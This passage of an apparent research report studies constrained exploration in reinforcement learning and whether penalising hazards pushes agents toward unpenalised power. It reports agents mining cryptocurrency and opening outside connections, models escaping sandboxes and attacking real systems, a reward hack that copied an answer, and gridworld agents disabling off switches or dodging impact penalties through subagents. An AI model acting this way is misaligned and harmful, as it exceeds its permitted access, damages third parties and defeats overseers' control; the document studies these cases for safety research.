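In MountainCar, speed is closer to a power-giving state, because it lets the car reach places it otherwise couldn't. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so the car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. The constraint doesn't penalize speed itself, but the forbidden zone is on the left, where the car makes its run-up, so avoiding the zone partly restricts how the car can gain power. The budget of 0.5 allows one step in the zone every two episodes. CEM's agent still covered the safe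 area, which suggests that the constraint left it enough room to gain speed. Without figures for how often each agent climbed the right-hand hill, we can't tell whether the constraint made those climbs more or less frequent.

### Using a constrained explorer as a guide

An explorer trained without a task can help another agent learn a task. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, trained a "guide" in a controlled setting where accidents were acceptable, then used it to protect a "student" learning a task where accidents had to be avoided. In the more successful version of their method, the student acts until it first incurs a cost, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The student also gets a bonus for acting like the guide, and this bonus grows when the student exceeds its budget.

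Their guide maximized the randomness of its actions plus a reward for the distance it moved at each step, so it wasn't strictly a coverage seeker. They left state entropy for future work. In three navigation tasks with ten seeds each, the guided student stayed within its budget throughout training. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the budget at first, and in the hardest task they never became safe. The only other method that stayed safe throughout relied on an expert already trained on the target task.

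Yang and Spaan then used CEM's policy as the guide in PointGoal and CarButton, and compared it with two other guides. MEPOL's policy helped the student earn high rewards quickly but barely improved its safety. The policy of the SAC-λ agent without a novelty reward kept the student safe, but the student performed worse than one that learned from scratch. The student guided by CEM's policy learned quickly and stayed safe.

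These transfer tests come closer to measuring power than the heat maps do. In Yang and colleagues' two harder tasks, the goal moves to a random position before each episode, so the student's average reward covers many goals. POWER also averages over goals, but it assumes the best possible policy for each one. The results suggest that poor exploration makes an explorer much less useful for later goals, but that a cost constraint needn't. However, all the goals were places on an open floor, so neither a guide nor a student needed to gain access to anything.

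Yang and colleagues also prove that a guide that is safe in training stays safe in the new environment if its expected costs are the same there and the new budget is at least as large. This guarantee limits only behavior that the cost function penalizes. A guide that learned to take every unpenalized key would count as safe, and a student rewarded for imitating it could learn to do the same.

### A guarantee for the final policy

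A safety weight that keeps reacting to recent costs can make an agent swing between too much caution and too little. *Policy Gradient Penalty*, the method of Wolf and colleagues, uses a fixed penalty parameter β instead. It minimizes

−H(d) + β · max(0, C(d) − b)²

where H is the entropy over state-action pairs, C(d) is the expected cost and b is the budget. In each round, the program runs a batch of episodes and estimates the occupancy measure from them. It then gives each state-action pair a temporary reward of roughly

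−ln d(s, a) − 2β · max(0, C(d) − b) · c(s, a)

and changes the policy slightly to earn more of it. The factor in front of c(s, a) acts as the safety weight. It is positive only while the agent exceeds its budget, so if the budget restricts the agent at all, a finite β leaves a small excess. In the earlier example with ten states, four of them hazards, an agent with a 10 percent budget would spend 16.2 percent of its time in hazards at β = 10 and 10.9 percent at β = 100.

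Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy can come within any chosen margin ε of both the best entropy and the budget, on average over training runs. An earlier method by Ying and colleagues guaranteed this only for an average over all the policies produced during training, so rounds that exceed the budget can be offset by rounds that stay under it. The number of episodes needed for the new guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the margin takes about 64 times as many. Wolf and colleagues found that batches much smaller than the theory requires worked in practice.

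Their guarantee concerns entropy, but it also limits how far the agent's time in power-giving states can be from its predicted value. Csiszar's geometry implies that if a policy within the budget has an entropy at most ε below the best, its occupancy measure diverges from the best one by at most ε. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the share of time it spends in any group of states then differs from the optimum by at most √(ε/2). For ε = 0.01 (with natural logarithms), that is about 7 percentage points. The predicted effect of forbidding the hot plate in the sixteen-state grid was only 1.8 points, so a policy could be very close to the best entropy and still hide or reverse that effect.

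Wolf and colleagues first tested the method on a grid called Frozen Lake, with four holes in the center. The cost is 50 in a hole and −0.001 elsewhere, and the average cost may not exceed zero, so the agent can spend at most about 0.002 percent of its time in holes. The final policy avoided the holes and reached an entropy slightly below that of an unconstrained explorer, which walked through them.

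They also tested SafeCartpole, in which a cart must stay within two units of a track's center while exploring the movements of its attached pole. The table compares their method with Ying and colleagues' method near the end of training, over ten seeds for the grid and five for the cart.

| Share of late policies that met the criterion | Policy Gradient Penalty | Ying and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
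| Grid: at most 0.1 over the limit | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid: at most 0.01 over the limit | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart: at most 0.1 over the limit | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart: at most 0.01 over the limit | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Cart: pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

Because a hole has a cost of 50, an excess of 0.1 on the grid corresponds to only about 0.2 percent of the time in holes. Once β was large enough, its value had little effect on the final result, but it affected the speed of training. The grid agent needed about 2,200 rounds at β = 0.005 and 10,000 at β = 100.

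In the cart experiment, as in MountainCar, the agent has to build up energy to reach new states. The pole starts hanging down, and the agent can reach the upper angles only by swinging it. Energy has no cost, and the constrained agent learned to acquire it. Later policies also moved the cart closer to the edge of the permitted region, because this raised the pole faster. The constraint didn't prevent the agent from gaining this modest kind of power. The experiment compared two constrained methods and had no unconstrained agent, so it doesn't show whether the constraint increased or reduced the time spent with the pole up.

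The Frozen Lake grid also has a weak counterpart to an off switch, since an episode ends when the agent enters the bottom-right tile. Under every method, the agent spent almost no time there. This doesn't establish that it avoided shutdown, because an agent that walked straight to the tile in every episode would also spend only one step on it each time. Episode lengths would show whether the agents delayed entering it.

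### Real robots, human preferences and other agents

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) combines safety with a related kind of exploration, in which a physical robot learns a repertoire of different skills without being told which ones to learn. The user writes a cost function by hand to define a set of safe states, mainly to prevent damage such as falls, and every skill must stay within the cost limit. A larger repertoire lets the robot do more, and this constraint does not limit the repertoire's size.

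*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses people's preferences to steer the agent towards skills they approve of. One of its environments contains hazards, and another contains a box that the robot can push. For each robot, the researchers sampled 1,000 skills and plotted the paths of the robot and the box. Few studies of exploration record an agent's effect on an object in this way, and such a record could serve as a simple measure of influence. When the researchers gave one of the method's settings a negative value, the agent instead discovered skills contrary to human values.

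The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and falls back on it when further exploration might exceed the budget. As the agent learns, it deliberately enlarges the set of policies it knows to be safe, because the best one may lie outside the initial set. Its options grow because it learns more about costs, so they would grow even in a room with no new places to reach and nothing to acquire.

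Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, studied teams of agents rewarded for varied observations, with costs for hazards such as collisions. In an exploration task where several rovers had to observe a target together, the teams performed about as well as unconstrained ones at half the cost. Three other tasks included an adversary that was also learning, and in one the team had to catch it. There, the reward for varied observations alone was enough to produce safe cooperation. This hints that a drive for variety can lead agents to affect others, but Aydeniz and colleagues report only task reward and cost, so the size of that influence is unknown.

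Some of the constrained comparison teams, which had no reward for varied observations, avoided collisions by standing still and failed the task. The overcautious SAC-λ agents behaved similarly. The theory of displacement assumes that an agent finds the best permitted coverage, but a weak explorer may respond to a cost by doing less of everything, including gaining power.

### Environments with nothing to unlock

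Yang and Spaan, Yang and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues, and Aydeniz and colleagues don't report reachable states, POWER or empowerment. Their environments contain no keys, locks or money, and only those of Aydeniz and colleagues contain other learning agents. Yang and Spaan mention a resource, an electric car's battery, as an example of a budget, but the cost would apply to using up the battery, not to acquiring a larger one.

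An environment like BasicNav can't show an expansion of power, because the agent can go from any part of the floor to any other. Given enough time, it can reach the same states wherever it is and whatever it has done before. If researchers counted these states with and without costs, they would find no difference, even if costs strongly encouraged agents to gain power in other environments. Over a few steps, some positions and speeds do let the agent reach more states than others, but it loses this advantage as soon as it moves on or slows down.

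If the agent can always fetch the key, its long-run reach is the same whether or not it has the key with it. An experiment that adds a key therefore has to measure reach over a short period or assume that the agent can't return to the hook.

### A test with unpenalized keys

A suitable experiment could use a hall of 40 cells and a locked wing of 20. This design and the predictions below are original to this report. The key works as it does in the sixteen-state grid, so the agent can reach 40 states without it and 60 with it. The experimenter sets the budget to zero and varies the number and location of hazard cells.

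The table shows the share of its time that an ideal coverage seeker would hold the key if the remaining cells stay connected. The percentages in the first column refer to the cells in the area named in each column heading.

| Cells penalized | Hall | Wing | Hall and wing alike | Hall, with hazards blocking the way to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 57.9% | 60% | 0 |
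| 50% | 66.7% | 55.6% | 60% | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 52.9% | 60% | 0 |

The experimenter would also record how many cells the agent could reach from each state if it could no longer take or return the key. The count is 40 without the key and 60 with it, so the average without costs is 52. With half the hall penalized, the average rises to 53.3 if hazards still count as reachable and falls to 33.3 if they don't. The agent would have slightly more power over its environment, since a penalty doesn't physically prevent it from entering hazards, but fewer options that its designer allows.

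Two control conditions would help explain a change. The first replaces the hazards with solid blocks. An ideal agent with a zero budget should hold the key equally often in both versions, so any difference would suggest an effect of learning from costs. In the second, the key opens nothing. The agent should then hold it half the time, however many hall cells are hazards, because it has the same number of states to cover with and without the key. An increase with the working key but not with the useless one would show that the agent holds the key for access and not just for variety.

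With only 100 states, the experimenter can calculate the best occupancy measure exactly before training any agents. If CEM's agent then held the key less often than predicted, the experimenter could attribute the shortfall to poor exploration rather than to a flaw in the theory. Agents that maximize state-action entropy, as Wolf and colleagues' do, would need their own predictions. Penalizing three quarters of the hall should add 15 points to the time with the key, but penalizing one quarter should add only 2.5, which an imperfect learner could easily miss.

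When hazards block the way to the key, small positive budgets are worth testing separately, because their effect can differ sharply from that of a complete ban, as in the walled grid. The experimenter could also add a second agent that needs the key at random moments and record how often it finds the hook empty.

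## What can agents trained on tasks tell us about unpenalized power?

Some agents trained to complete tasks have taken computing power, network access or passwords that nobody offered them. These cases are only indirect evidence about agents rewarded for coverage, because the rewards came from finishing the task. Each case's relevance depends on whether the agent had any drive to explore, whether its designers penalized anything, and whether its route to power was unpenalized.

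### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source coding agent. ROME is a language model with 30 billion parameters that runs commands, edits files and reads the results. During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward only when its work passed all of a task's unit tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should. It trained in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach.

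Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers where an agent was being trained. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The developers saw in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

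In one case, the agent opened a connection to an outside address. This kind of connection can bypass filters on incoming traffic and weaken human supervision. The agent also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

An outside connection lets an agent reach more states, and mining turns computing time into money, so both actions could increase its power. The developers don't describe any exploration bonus or cost in the agent's reward. The sandboxes had network rules, but breaking them didn't reduce the reward, so both actions were unpenalized even though nobody had permitted them.

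### Noise, reasoning or habit?

During training, a language model picks its actions partly at random, which lets it try different approaches. Because it has learned from text that describes many procedures like setting up a mining operation, one unlikely first step can start the whole routine. If mining instead took ten independent random choices, each with a 1 percent chance of being right, the full sequence would appear once in 10²⁰ attempts. Suppose the unlikely first step had a chance of one in a thousand per episode. The developers kept about 2,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, so sixteen attempts at each would produce about 32 incidents. The irregular timing of the alerts fits this explanation.

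The developers call the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. An action is instrumental if it helps the agent achieve something else. An outside connection could be instrumental if, for example, the agent needed to download a missing file. This explanation fits mining less well, because the unit tests didn't reward money and the agent had no evident use for it. The account of the incident includes no record of the agent planning to use the money and no finding that it mined more often when extra resources would have helped with the task, either of which might be evidence of instrumental reasoning.

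Training could also have strengthened a useless habit by accident. ROME's training algorithm divides each episode into chunks, most of which end with the use of a tool, and gives chunk k the credit

Gₖ = γ^Δ × R

where R is the reward at the end of the episode, Δ is the number of chunks between chunk k and the end, and γ is the discount factor. If γ were 0.95, a chunk ten places from the end of a successful episode would get 60 percent of the full credit, whether or not it contributed to the success. A mining command in that episode would be reinforced along with the useful commands. In the basic form of the algorithm, this effect averages out over many episodes, because the alternatives to mining get just as much credit. Over a few episodes, chance could still favor mining. If training had steadily strengthened the habit, however, the alerts should have become more frequent, and the developers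 saw no clear pattern over time.

ROME may also have learned some of these behaviors before reinforcement learning. Its developers drew on terminal sessions from system administration, where connecting to other machines is routine. Or a file in one of the practice repositories may have contained malicious instructions. The developers report that the behaviors arose without explicit instruction, but they don't describe searching the repositories for hidden instructions.

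The simplest explanation for the mining is that the agent started a familiar routine by chance, since this doesn't require it to want money. The evidence is too thin to rule out the other explanations. The account omits how many episodes involved mining, how much computing power the agent used, and whether those episodes passed their tests. It also includes no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the behavior.

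The developers responded by building ordinary tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding task in which changing protected system files looks like a shortcut. They paired these tasks with example solutions that avoided the unsafe step, and used them in later training. This teaches the agent safer behavior without explicitly penalizing its use of processors or network access. The account gives no before-and-after figures for mining or outside connections.

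### Power scores in text games

Incident reports rarely measure power, but a 2023 benchmark called MACHIAVELLI does. Pan and colleagues built it from text-based stories in which an agent chooses actions from a menu and gets rewards for achieving goals. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark gives separate scores for power, ethical violations (actions that break a predefined moral rule) and disutility (harm to people's well-being).

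The power score has four sources: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. It adds up the amounts of each over a playthrough and averages the totals over many playthroughs:

Power = average of Σₜ (energyₜ + moneyₜ + well-beingₜ + social influenceₜ)

This score depends on what happens along the agent's path, whereas POWER and empowerment measure what the agent could do next. Picking up a key would add nothing to the score unless it led to a change in one of the four quantities.

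*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, summarizes the benchmark's early results. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behavior. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically. These results suggest that training for success alone can encourage harmful behavior, but they don't show whether a penalty on violations would also reduce power. The benchmark counts power-seeking as one kind of unethical behavior, so an overall improvement could come entirely from fewer violations, with no drop in power-seeking.

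An invented example shows why the effect could go either way. A character needs money for a voyage and has three ways to get it.

| Way to get the money | Violations | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Rob a merchant | 1 | 10 |
| Run a shop | 0 | 12 |
| Work as a deckhand | 0 | 3 |

Suppose robbery is the fastest option and earns the most game points. A large enough penalty on violations makes the agent choose the shop or the deckhand's job instead. The power score rises from 10 to 12 if the shop earns more game points than the job, and falls to 3 if the job earns more. To find out which happens in practice, researchers would have to penalize only violations and compare the power scores with and without the penalty.

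*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* studied test-time policy shaping, a method for steering agents after training. It used the ten test games with the highest coverage of ethical attributes and the ten most common of the benchmark's thirteen types of violation. This choice provides plenty of violations to study, but violations and power may be related differently in these games than in the benchmark as a whole.

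### Agents whose tools stopped working

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models and datasets, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. OpenAI's technical report says the agents also used other organizations' publicly exposed credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and that the research model was the main driver.

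OpenAI found stronger evidence of a learned habit than ROME's developers did. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards this way. One agent that had to recreate a program exploited a flaw to gain access to the original, copied the answer and received the reward for completing the task. OpenAI concluded that training may have reinforced some of the behaviors that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, which is a weaker claim than saying that training caused it.

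This case comes closest to displacement. The agents turned to another route when they couldn't use the intended one, much as the argument about nearest unblocked strategies predicts, although a broken tool, rather than a penalty, blocked the intended route. They also had a strong reason to find a substitute, since they would otherwise have failed the task, whereas a coverage seeker that loses access to some states has no such reason.

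### Claude models that attacked real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found three cases of a model gaining unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from a group of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

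In all four cases, the model had a security exercise to solve and was told that its environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic judged that the models' actions were misaligned, but that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

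The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behavior more often. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent of runs, whereas Anthropic's first search found three serious incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. The two figures count different things, and the transcripts in the larger set came from many different tests, so neither is a general rate for the model.

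Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated one of these runs, in which the model tried to attack real people through software they might use. They repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid arguments for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

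Mistaken beliefs about the environment therefore explain only part of the behavior. It also doesn't look like a general drive for power, since Anthropic's four cases all involved attempts to solve the assigned exercise. Anthropic found other incidents in fewer than 0.01 percent of the Claude Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, and reports that these were also aimed at the user's task rather than any independent goal. However, an outside tester observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

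These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often agents take unpenalized access, because people hear only about those that somebody noticed and disclosed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, notes in its catalog *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that public reports often contain very limited information, which makes incidents hard to grade and interpret.

### How often models leave a weak sandbox

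Controlled tests give more useful rates. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside each sandbox, such as a file or a credential, would help the model finish its task, but no prompt tells the model that it may leave. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 26 types of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, with the safeguards of released products switched off.

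The results depend heavily on what counts as taking access. The newest models in the test, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They misused what they found, meaning they used it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Among the newest models, at most about one in thirteen scenarios with outside access also involved misuse.

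A separate Anthropic evaluation, with more than 1,800 scenarios, measured how often models used credentials or files from outside their sandbox. Faisal reports rates of 39 percent for Mythos 5, 5.1 percent for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with the more widely available Fable 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The 3.1 percent rate is consistent with the 21 to 32 percent in Siren, because a model can look outside its sandbox without using anything there.

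Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models do better. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Siren, Anthropic's researchers think that examples and practice environments that taught models to respect boundaries may have helped, along with other factors they haven't yet identified. The improvement therefore can't be credited to a cost on access. The article also reports Anthropic's warning that the rates come from a particular test and aren't probabilities of escape in ordinary use.

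Anthropic also changed the prompts to see what made models cross boundaries. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. The instruction to search thoroughly is the closest thing to a coverage drive in any of these cases. The result is weak evidence that such a drive makes agents more likely to cross a boundary, but broad authority could have the same effect without any drive to explore.

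Stating the boundary had an even larger effect. When the prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and report when something needed was missing, models became 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Giving models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. With both measures and an automatic check of each action before it ran, models reached outside in at most 3.7 percent of scenarios.

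These measures all target the boundary itself. None of them tests what happens to outside access when designers penalize something else.

### From task agents to coverage seekers

The table compares the cases. "None described" means that the developers' accounts mention no such feature.

| Case | Drive to explore | Explicit cost | Route to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | None described | None described | Against network rules, but no cost |
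| MACHIAVELLI agents without guardrails | None described | None | Scored, but no cost |
| OpenAI's agents in training | None described | None described | Sometimes earned a reward |
| Claude in security tests | None described | None described | Outside the test's scope, but no cost |
| Claude in Siren | Some prompts asked for a thorough search | None described | Never permitted, but no cost |

The last column supports one assumption behind the theory of displacement, that designers leave access and resources unpenalized. The developers of these task agents left routes to both open, and the agents found some of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives another example. In tests inside the company's own sandbox software, Claude used configuration errors but didn't break through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources.

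As the other two columns show, none of these cases compares the same agent with and without a cost on some hazard, so they can't be used to detect displacement. ROME's developers could have made a version of this comparison by penalizing the network probes and recording whether mining became more common.

The rates for task agents don't apply to coverage seekers either. For example, a weak sandbox might have 100 states inside and 10 outside, with an agent free to move between them. A task agent might leave only when something outside would help, perhaps in a quarter of its episodes. A coverage seeker would leave in every sufficiently long episode, even if everything outside were useless for any task, but it would spend only 9.1 percent of its time outside. If a designer then forbade 40 of the states inside, that share would rise to 14.3 percent. The task agent would leave more often only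 if those 40 states included something it needed for its task.

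## Can a designer put a price on power itself?

The constraints in published experiments on coverage applied only to hazards, so they did not limit gains in power. A designer could also penalize power, approve actions in advance, or limit how far the agent may depart from familiar behavior. Each of these remedies reduces coverage, and most still shift some of the agent's time towards whatever they don't restrict. The figures below for coverage seekers are original calculations.

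### A complete list of bad routes

A cost function has no gaps if it covers every route to the unwanted result. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment small enough to prove that a list of these routes is complete. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry patches to the bin one at a time or hide a patch under a rug. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the robot's reward comes from a sensor that detects only which cells look dirty. Osei therefore added a cost of 1 each for covering a patch and for ending the episode while carrying dirt.

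| What happens to a patch | Sensor reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same is true of the totals for an episode. If a program kept the robot's total cost in each episode at or below K, the true reward would be at least the sensor reward minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei's experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of a hard limit.

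| Patches of dirt in the final test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Covered | 2 | 0 |
| Picked up and never delivered | 0 | 1 |
| Left alone | 2 | 1 |

The penalized robot must have ended the episode still carrying dirt, because its recorded cost was 1 and it covered nothing. Yet Osei describes it as free of both exploits.

The robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations in its memory, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalized robot. This suggests that the penalty wasn't enough by itself. Osei tested one layout and knew both exploits beforehand. If the robot could also have pushed dirt out of the sensor's view, it would have gained reward without a penalty, and the equation would no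 longer have held.

A designer could list every way to gain access in the sixteen-state grid, where the agent can get the key only from the hook. An agent forbidden to take the key could not reach ten of the sixteen states. In an office, an agent might borrow a key, copy it, order another or persuade somebody to open the door, and the designer could not prove that this list was complete.

### A penalty on changes in ability

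A designer who can't list the routes to power could try to measure power and charge for changes in it. The best-known method of this kind is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed as a way to avoid side effects. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent's reward R becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

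Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward that the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty grows with any change, up or down, in the agent's ability to pursue these goals. Counting gains matters for limiting power. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

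*Conservative Agency* tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. An agent without the penalty caused the side effect in three of them. The full method avoided it in all five, but small changes to the formula caused new failures.

| Change to the penalty | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Counted only losses of ability | Disabled its off switch |
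| Looked only one step ahead | Disabled its off switch |
| Compared with a world where the agent had never acted | Rescued a vase from a conveyor belt for the reward, then put it back to break |
| Compared with the starting state | Disabled its off switch, and in another world blocked a pallet that it should have let pass |

The second failure occurs because, when the switch takes effect two steps from now, an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable it on the next. Disabling the switch immediately therefore changes the agent's measured ability to stay on by only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests.

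The method also worked in a much larger environment. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied it to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living patterns grow and die, using a single auxiliary goal that the program learned from random exploration. In the hardest of four tasks, the penalized agent earned 111 percent of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. In the other three, it caused between 28 and about 75 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects. These figures measure damage to existing patterns, not the agent's power.

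Later work has mostly changed how the penalty works in practice. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that the original method requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal, provides no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about the rate of harm. They therefore replace the values with scores from several overseers and adjust λ after each outcome.

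### What would the penalty charge for a key?

The penalty assigns a number to each state and action, so a designer could use it as the cost function of a coverage seeker. Suppose each of the grid's sixteen states has one auxiliary goal, which rewards the agent for every step it spends in that state. At a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for taking the key from its hook is about 0.004. Every step across the floor has the same penalty, because it brings the agent one step closer to some goals and one step farther from the others. Taking the key works the same way, since the agent can always come back for it or return it.

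The result is very different if this is the agent's last chance to take the key. It must then choose between ten states with the key and six without, and taking the key has a cost of about 2.7. If the auxiliary goals instead assigned a random value to every state, the cost would be only about 0.14 for a very patient agent, because both groups usually include a state of high value. The designer's choice of auxiliary goals can therefore change the cost of taking the same key by a factor of about twenty.

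The agent also incurs this penalty only once. On the next step, the formula compares its actions with standing still while holding the key, so keeping the key adds no further penalty.

Other measures of power have different flaws. A designer might penalize any increase in the number of states the agent can reach within two steps. At the hook, that number is eight both before and after the agent takes the key, so taking the key would incur no penalty. Walking from cell 1 to the hook would incur one, because the number rises from six to eight. Other researchers had proposed minimizing empowerment, but *Conservative Agency* argues that the result depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

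### How an agent can look weak

An agent can also exploit a penalty on its own options by giving some of them up. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains this with a robot that gets a reward for reaching a blue button. The designer's penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach a red button, and the shortest route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The robot can build a second robot that takes the short route while it stays put. The first robot's ability to reach the red button doesn't change, so there is no penalty.

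The first robot could get around the rule without the second. If it disabled its ability to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. The rule was against being able to press the button, but it would then only prevent the robot from pressing it.

A coverage seeker is especially well placed to use this loophole, because it needs to visit states but doesn't need to have options. Suppose the agent could lock itself into a timetable at the start of a 160-step episode. It spends ten steps in each of cells 1, 2, 3, 6, 5 and 4, takes the key, and then spends ten steps in each of cells 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 3, 7, 8, 10 and 9. This gives it the maximum entropy of 4 bits. But once it is locked in, it has no choices left, so its empowerment is zero throughout. A penalty on gains in empowerment would stay at zero while the agent took the key and visited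 the locked room.

### Measuring other people's power

A designer might care less about the agent's power than about its effect on other people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures people's ability to attain a wide range of goals, given what they know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) examines an AI system that tries to increase this kind of power and distribute it fairly. The paper calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's power grows along with the robot's.

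In the grid, a designer could assign a cost to every step on which another person would find the hook empty. With one key, this is the same as assigning a cost to holding it. With a spare key on a second hook, the cost would be zero and the agent could cover all sixteen states. This approach would then preserve more coverage than a direct cost on the agent's power, but only if the designer knew what other people might need. It can also give the agent new reasons to hold on to power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists protecting the system's own existence and functionality among the incentives its objective produces.

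### A budget for keys and money

The simplest way to penalize power is to limit the agent's time in states that give it power, as well as its time in hazards. In the example with ten states, four are hazards, three are ordinary and three give the agent power. Limiting hazards alone to 10 percent of the agent's time raised its time in power-giving states from 30 to 45 percent. In the table, that limit stays in place and a second one applies to power-giving states.

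| Limit on power-giving states | Power-giving states | Ordinary states | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 3.00 bits |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 2.92 bits |
| 20% | 20% | 70% | 2.78 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.55 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 2.10 bits |

A limit of 30 percent undoes the displacement, returning the agent to its original time in power-giving states, and lowers its entropy by only 0.07 bits. Tightening the limit from 10 percent to a complete ban lowers its entropy by 0.45 bits.

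The two limits need to be separate. If hazards and power-giving states shared a single limit of 40 percent, the agent would spread that time evenly over all seven states. It would then spend 23 percent of its time in hazards, more than twice the original limit.

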